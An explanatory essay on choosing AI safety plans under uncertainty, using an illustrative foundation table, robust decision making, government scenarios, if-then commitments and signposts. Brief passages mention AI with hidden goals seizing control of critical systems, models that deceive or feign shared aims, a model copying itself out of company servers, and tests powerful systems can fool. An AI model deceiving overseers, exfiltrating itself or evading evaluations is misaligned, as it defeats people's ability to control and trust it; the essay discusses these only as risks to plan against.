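Suppose a foundation, much larger than the charity, is choosing among three plans. It could pay for safeguards that fit today's training methods. It could build emergency capacity, such as staff who can examine an unfamiliar kind of model and agreed ways to halt a project. Or it could train people who will be useful in about ten years. Its directors consider a future where AI arrives soon in a familiar world, one where AI abilities jump abruptly, and one where AI arrives later in a world that has changed a lot. All the figures in the table are invented, and the last three rows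 show how many percentage points each plan adds to the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

| | Near | Abrupt jump | Later and different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this future | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| Chance of success without the foundation | 70% | 30% | 85% |
| Safeguards add | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Emergency capacity adds | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Training adds | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Each rule compares different figures from this table.

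| Rule | What it compares | Safeguards | Emergency capacity | Training | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the present | Points in the near future | 6 | 3 | 0 | Safeguards |
| Maximin | Lowest chance of success in any future | 31% | 39% | 30% | Emergency capacity |
| Minimax regret | Largest shortfall from the best plan | 8 | 5 | 9 | Emergency capacity |
| Highest leverage | Points after a jump, where a plan can add most | 1 | 9 | 0 | Emergency capacity |
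| Most achievable | Points in the later future, where success is likeliest | 2 | 2 | 7 | Training |
| Probability × leverage | Points in the later future, where this product is highest | 2 | 2 | 7 | Training |
| Expected value | Points in all three futures, weighted by probability | 3.65 | 3.50 | 2.80 | Safeguards |

The sixth rule would lead the directors to choose training, the plan with the lowest expected value, even though the rule looks like a sensible compromise. It multiplies each future's probability by the most any plan could add there, which gives 2.7 for the near future, 1.35 for the jump and 2.8 for the later one. The directors would therefore prepare for the later future, where training earns all its 2.8 points, although safeguards earn 2.7 in the near future and another 0.95 across the other two.

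The directors should start with the plans and add up what each would achieve in every future. Choosing a future first and then looking for the best plan in it is a mistake because it ignores transfer, meaning what a plan made for one future would achieve in the others. The similarity rule gives the same answer as the full sum here only by luck, and with other figures it could easily have led to the worst plan.

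### A lead of 0.15 points

The full sum does little to settle the choice either, because safeguards beat emergency capacity by only 0.15 points. If the probability of a jump rises above about 16.6%, and the other two futures stay equally likely relative to each other as before, emergency capacity scores higher. Nobody can estimate the probability of a jump precisely enough to tell 15% from 17%.

The result is just as sensitive to how well safeguards built for today's methods transfer to the later future. If they added less than about 1.6 points there, instead of the assumed 2, emergency capacity would have the higher expected value. If they added nothing, their expected value would fall to 2.85. Since there is so little evidence on how well AI safety work transfers, the directors should conclude that the two plans are about equally good. A foundation that had already started on emergency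 capacity would gain about 4% in expected value by switching, which might not cover the cost of the change.

Most foundations can also divide their money. Suppose the benefits of the plans add together and each plan's benefit grows with the square root of the effort put into it, so that a quarter of the budget achieves half as much as all of it would. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the shares spent on safeguards, emergency capacity and training, the expected benefit is:

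*3.65√a + 3.50√b + 2.80√c, where a + b + c = 1*

The total expected value is highest when each plan's share of effort is proportional to the square of that plan's expected value. The squares are 13.3, 12.3 and 7.8, so the best split is about 40%, 37% and 23%. This split is worth 5.8 points, compared with 3.65 for putting all the effort into safeguards.

The exact shares hardly matter. Three equal shares would be worth 5.7 points. If the true probability of a jump were 20%, the best split would be 36%, 43% and 21%, but a foundation that kept the old split would lose only about a hundredth of a point. Directors who have to pick a single plan need to know whether the probability is above or below 16.6%, but this matters little if they can split the budget.

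Both assumptions behind the split could be wrong. Safeguards and emergency capacity each add 2 points in the later future, but if both would catch the same faults, together they could add only 2. The square root may also exaggerate how quickly returns diminish. If benefits grew with the 0.8 power of effort instead, the best split would be 48%, 39% and 13%. With no diminishing returns, the whole budget should go to safeguards. Some work also has a minimum size. A team meant to halt a dangerous project at any hour may be useless with a third of the staff it needs.

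### Testing a plan against many futures

The split still depends on a table of probabilities that another group of directors might reject. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) proposed a method for such cases, called robust decision making. They developed it at the research institute RAND for "deep uncertainty", in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how the important factors affect one another, how likely different values of those factors are, or which outcomes are better. Analysts look for a plan that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, under a very wide range of assumptions, rather than the best plan under one forecast.

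The analysts first list the available actions, the uncertainties outside anyone's control, how the two might interact, and the standards different people would use to judge the results. A computer combines these into hundreds to millions of scenarios. People suggest a plan, the computer searches for scenarios where the plan does badly, and people use those failures to improve it.

Lempert and his colleagues tried this on economic growth and environmental damage over the 21st century. They found no fixed policy that worked well across the scenarios. The best candidate set ten-year environmental targets and adjusted policy every year to meet them, unless the cost became too high. It did well under four different sets of values. They then asked RAND experts, standing in for interest groups, to imagine surprises that broke with current trends, and tested the policy against those too. They described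 the few futures in which it still failed, so that anyone adopting it would know the risks. They presented this as a demonstration, with too little detail to support actual environmental policy.

The foundation can do a simple version by hand. It can let the probability of the near future range from 30% to 60% and that of the jump from 5% to 30%, with the later future taking the rest. It can also assume that returns don't diminish, which weakens the case for splitting effort and so makes the test harder.

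| Use of the budget | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value | Largest shortfall from the best single plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on safeguards | 2.90 | 4.35 | 1.50 |
| All on emergency capacity | 2.65 | 4.70 | 1.90 |
| All on training | 0.70 | 4.55 | 4.00 |
| Split 40/37/23 | 3.29 | 3.54 | 1.26 |

The split never comes first, but it never does worse than 3.29 points, and directors who disagree about the probabilities could all accept it. Whether "never far behind" is the right standard is a philosophical question. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) assess the advice to choose plans that are good enough across many futures, and they have to choose among several ways of stating it. Policymakers sometimes ask for a stricter standard. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants at a January meeting on AI and national security, which two members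 of Congress attended, discussed "no-regrets" actions that the US government could take. None of the foundation's plans is literally "no-regrets", because each falls short of another plan in at least one future.

Robust decision making also doesn't remove the need for judgements of probability, since somebody had to choose the range of 5% to 30% for a jump. If we drop the ranges and let the three probabilities take any values in steps of ten percentage points, there are 66 combinations, and emergency capacity is the best plan in 37 of them. This isn't strong support for emergency capacity, because the count treats all the combinations as equally believable, and 36 of them give a jump a probability of at least 30%.

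Most of this work has only been proposed for AI, not carried out. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* suggests using existing software to generate thousands of scenarios and design policies that work in nearly all of them. Someone would first have to write a model of how AI progress, companies and governments affect one another. If that model left out sudden government action, none of its scenarios would have included the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5.

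### A handful of contrasting stories

Scenario planning is an older and simpler method. Planners write a few contrasting stories about the future and ask how a policy would do in each. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the British government's chief scientific adviser published in June 2026, has five stories built from six uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, how widely people use it and how far countries cooperate. In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 and AI disappoints investors. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work from 2029, and has hidden goals and significant control over critical systems.

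AI advances in every story. Even in "Slow Burn", it writes nearly all code by 2030. A department that tests its policies only against the present would therefore be assuming less change than the government's advisers did in their slowest story.

Choosing the stories is the hard part, because the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. For its first set, in 2023, the office gave each of five uncertainties two extremes, which made 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to pick five. Longer lists are harder to handle. According to Convergence Analysis, a research group, Hua and Belfield had 486 combinations in their study of European competition law and ended up considering most factors separately. That misses how factors interact. For example, slow progress might be better if alignment is hard, but fast progress might be better if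 it is easy. Kilian and colleagues reduced more than 15 million combinations to four stories by grouping experts' forecasts, so the quality of the stories depends on the quality of those forecasts.

Planners can also discard a future that matters. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its 2025 scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations. It discarded any in which the US and China entered an all-out AI race before AI could automate AI research, because it considered this unrealistic. It also left out futures in which powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it thought misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it considered these futures unlikely. That is reasonable for a readable report, but a government deciding whether to restrict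 open models needs to consider the case in which the restriction turns out to be unnecessary.

The British scenarios come without probabilities, which makes it easier for departments to share them. A department can use them to find where its policy fails, but not to decide how much to spend on fixing it. The foundation's training plan achieves nothing in two of its three futures, and how serious that is depends on how likely those two are.

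### Promising now and paying later

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes how people can agree on a plan without agreeing on dates. The commitment takes the form "if an AI model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place", and the developer must delay development or release if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that customers couldn't get that help from it. People who expect this ability next year will think the commitment important, and those who expect it in thirty years can also accept it because until then it requires little more than testing.

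The foundation could use an if-then commitment as a cheap substitute for emergency capacity, spending everything on safeguards and promising to move the money if it saw signs of a jump. Suppose that with enough warning it could still add 4.5 of the 9 points available after a jump. If the warning always came, the promise would raise the expected value of the safeguards plan from 3.65 to about 4.2. But if-then commitments work best against dangers that approach gradually, and an abrupt jump is by definition hard to see coming. If the warning came only one time in five, the expected value would be about 3.8.

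Karnofsky himself listed other limits. Tests cannot fully rule out a dangerous ability. Some harms build up over many small incidents and never reach a clear threshold. Voluntary promises are unlikely to survive strong commercial pressure. Today's conditions may also look irrelevant in a few years if the important danger turns out to be a different one.

Karnofsky took less seriously in 2024 a problem that has since arisen in practice, which is that a company may be unable to show whether its model's risk is low or high. By May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its best model posed little risk of helping people make biological weapons, so it switched on stronger protections. Nine months later, Karnofsky reported in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this gap the "grey zone". A company in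 it has to take precautions but can't persuade governments or competitors to do the same. Anthropic sought better evidence by supporting a long laboratory trial, but found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, even if it had, because the company would then have had to pause or slow down on its own. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements. He led the rewriting of the policy and is married to Anthropic's president, so his account is likely to be sympathetic. But this admission is unflattering, and GovAI reports that the company gave the same incentive as one of its reasons for the change.

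Karnofsky now thinks such promises work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's commitment to stop people from tricking its models into giving weapons advice got many busy departments to cooperate, and he believes the company wouldn't have managed it otherwise. Protection against theft by the most capable governments was so far out of reach that the goal produced little useful work. He compares this to running a 5K, where a runner goes faster when trying for a personal best than when trying for a world record. The comparison works for motivating staff but less well for deciding whether a model is safe, because the protection needed doesn't depend on what the company can achieve.

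The retreat also has a drawback, because other planners can place little reliance on a commitment that its author can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the retreat as a matter of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a related complaint about the whole field. It lists conditions for a pause that someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI that deceives people or pretends to share their aims. Models have since met or nearly met these conditions, and the paper concludes that companies should pause now. The argument is weakened by how easy it is to choose conditions in hindsight that one knows have been met, which is a good reason to write them down beforehand.

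*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) combines if-then commitments with robust decision making. Mengesha criticises companies' policies for concentrating on preventing disasters and including little about how everyone would respond together if prevention failed. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's computers but be unable to improve itself, and nobody would be sure how serious this was or who should act. Mengesha proposes a public register of such scenarios, in which AI companies, cloud providers, government agencies and operators of essential services would each file what they would do, at what point and with what resources. The authority running the register could then spot gaps, such as two organisations each waiting for the other. A company might also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when the condition it had set was met.

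A bond would help with trust, because the company would lose money if it broke its promise. It wouldn't settle cases where it's unclear whether the condition has been met, and it might make them harder to settle, since the company would have one more reason to deny that it had been. Someone with no stake in the answer would have to do the measuring.

### Signposts for each assumption

Whichever method it uses, the foundation should write down its assumptions and what would show that each one no longer holds. A useful signpost specifies what to measure, who will measure it and what will happen next. Some of the Centre for Future Generations' definitions are precise enough to borrow. The Centre counts a developer as a clear front-runner if it is at least a year ahead of its competitors, and AI research as automated if AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold.

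| Assumption | Signpost | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stays smooth relative to inputs | A new model beats a written forecast by more than twice the usual error | Move staff to emergency capacity |
| Training methods stay the same | The best models go on learning after release | Test every safeguard again |
| The leading companies are closely matched | One developer is a year ahead of the rest | Revise advice that relies on competitors |
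| Companies decide when to release models | A government blocks or withdraws one | Bring officials into the plan |
| AI arrives soon | AI research has not sped up threefold by a set date | Move money to training |

The fourth of these signposts would have appeared in June 2026, when no test of AI ability showed anything unusual.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests two more, for planners who assume that AI will take a long time. They should reconsider if AI can complete several-week software projects by itself, or if it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. The word "substantially" could lead to the kind of argument that Anthropic had about its thresholds. The report also advises planners to check several imperfect signals together, and warns that yearly reviews will be too slow if transformative AI comes in the late 2020s.

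Mengesha points out that badly set triggers can raise false alarms, which use up credibility and create pressure to relax the rules, or miss real changes, which lets harm build up unnoticed. Suppose the foundation checks five independent signposts every quarter and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. At least one will go off by chance in 23% of quarters, or nearly once a year, while two or more will go off together in only 2.3%. But a real jump might show up in only one of them at first. The foundation could therefore hold a meeting when one signpost goes off and move money when two do, or when a single sign is so serious that waiting would be reckless. Mengesha also warns that without steady funding to keep the measurements up to date, such systems decay into occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

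The last row of the table is the easiest to forget because no event draws attention to it. Suppose the near future and the jump would each arrive within three years or not at all, with each year equally likely. After one year without either, and with no other news, the probabilities become 37.5% for the near future, 12.5% for the jump and 50% for the later one. The expected values are then 3.38 for safeguards, 3.25 for emergency capacity and 3.50 for training, so training, which was clearly the worst plan, is now slightly ahead. After two uneventful years, it leads by 4.67 to 2.92. In a year like 2026, faster progress could easily cancel this effect. Directors who never make this calculation will still be paying for safeguards in year three for reasons that no longer apply.

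### Repeating the near scenario

Karnofsky hoped that nearcasting would become more useful with repetition. If people keep asking what to do if transformative AI is about to arrive, they can see how the answers change as the world changes. He suspected they would learn more this way than by steadily refining a plan for AI thirty years away, though he didn't consider repeated nearcasting a good way to learn.

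The British scenarios are a small test of whether a list of assumptions lasts. When the Government Office for Science repeated its 2023 exercise three years later, it found that its five uncertainties still covered the main questions. It changed them only slightly, giving job losses their own category, but entirely rewrote the evidence and the stories. So a planner can set up the list of assumptions once and then spend later rounds checking the answers.

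The comparison shows how long an answer stays current, but not whether the advice based on it was good. Repeated nearcasts could agree completely and still share the same mistake, such as trusting a test that powerful systems can fool.

A change of mind can also be mistaken for a change in the world. Suppose this year's nearcast drops four of last year's ten recommendations. If two teams working separately in the same month would also have disagreed about four, the difference between the years may mean nothing. It would be worth paying for two independent nearcasts at least once to find out how much they vary. After that, the authors should write each new version before rereading the old one, then note whether each changed recommendation is due to an event, a better argument, or a new author. They should also include a few predictions that they can check before the next round, because no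 other part of a nearcast can be tested against events.

RAND instead keeps the scenario much the same and changes the people in its "Day After AGI" games, in which officials and other experts respond to an imagined crisis in a two-hour meeting. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each scenario as both an emergency and a signpost on the way to a world transformed by AI. Girven, who works on the project, reports 52 sessions with nine scenarios in about a year. Repeating the games with different people can show which decisions groups find hard and which powers they discover they lack. It can't show how the right decision changes as AI improves, and players may behave differently in a real crisis.

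How often to repeat the exercise depends on how quickly the planner can act on the result. An AI company that releases several models a year should probably rewrite its near scenario every six months, since one from December 2025 was badly out of date within a year. A foundation could check its signposts every quarter and write a new scenario once a year, but move large sums less often, because work such as training students needs continuous funding. Every second round should start from the later scenario, because repeating only the near one would add knowledge about just one of the three futures.

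### Who should specialise

The 40/37/23 split is a good target for everyone's combined effort, but a small group can rarely follow it. Three researchers who each spend part of the week on safeguards, part on emergencies and part on teaching will probably do all three badly. They should specialise, and their choice of area depends on what others are already doing.

Suppose 70% of the field's money currently goes to safeguards and 15% each to emergency capacity and training. Under the square-root assumption, the good done by the next pound spent on a plan is proportional to the plan's expected value divided by the square root of its present share. A small donor then achieves about twice as much with emergency capacity as with safeguards, and about 1.7 times as much with training. Safeguards are therefore the worst use of this donor's money, even though they are the best single plan. Ord's advice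 that people shouldn't all make the same bet has the same basis.

If every small donor did this calculation at once, they would all move to emergency capacity and overfund it. They need to tell one another what they fund and review their choices after a year. Skills also matter. Someone who has spent ten years testing AI models may be three times as productive at that as at anything else, which would outweigh the donor's factor of two.

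A large funder should spread its money across areas, because it could soon fund all the good projects in any one of them. A government should do the same, because it is responsible for whichever future arrives. Much of its spending can go to measures that would help in many possible futures. RAND argues that resilience to AI accidents is one of these, because a country that loses the race to build advanced AI could still do better in the long run if it suffers less disruption from using it.

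An AI company has less freedom than either. It has to prepare for a jump in its own models' capabilities itself, because its staff would be the first to see one and might be the only people able to stop it. It can reasonably leave most of the training of new researchers to other organisations.
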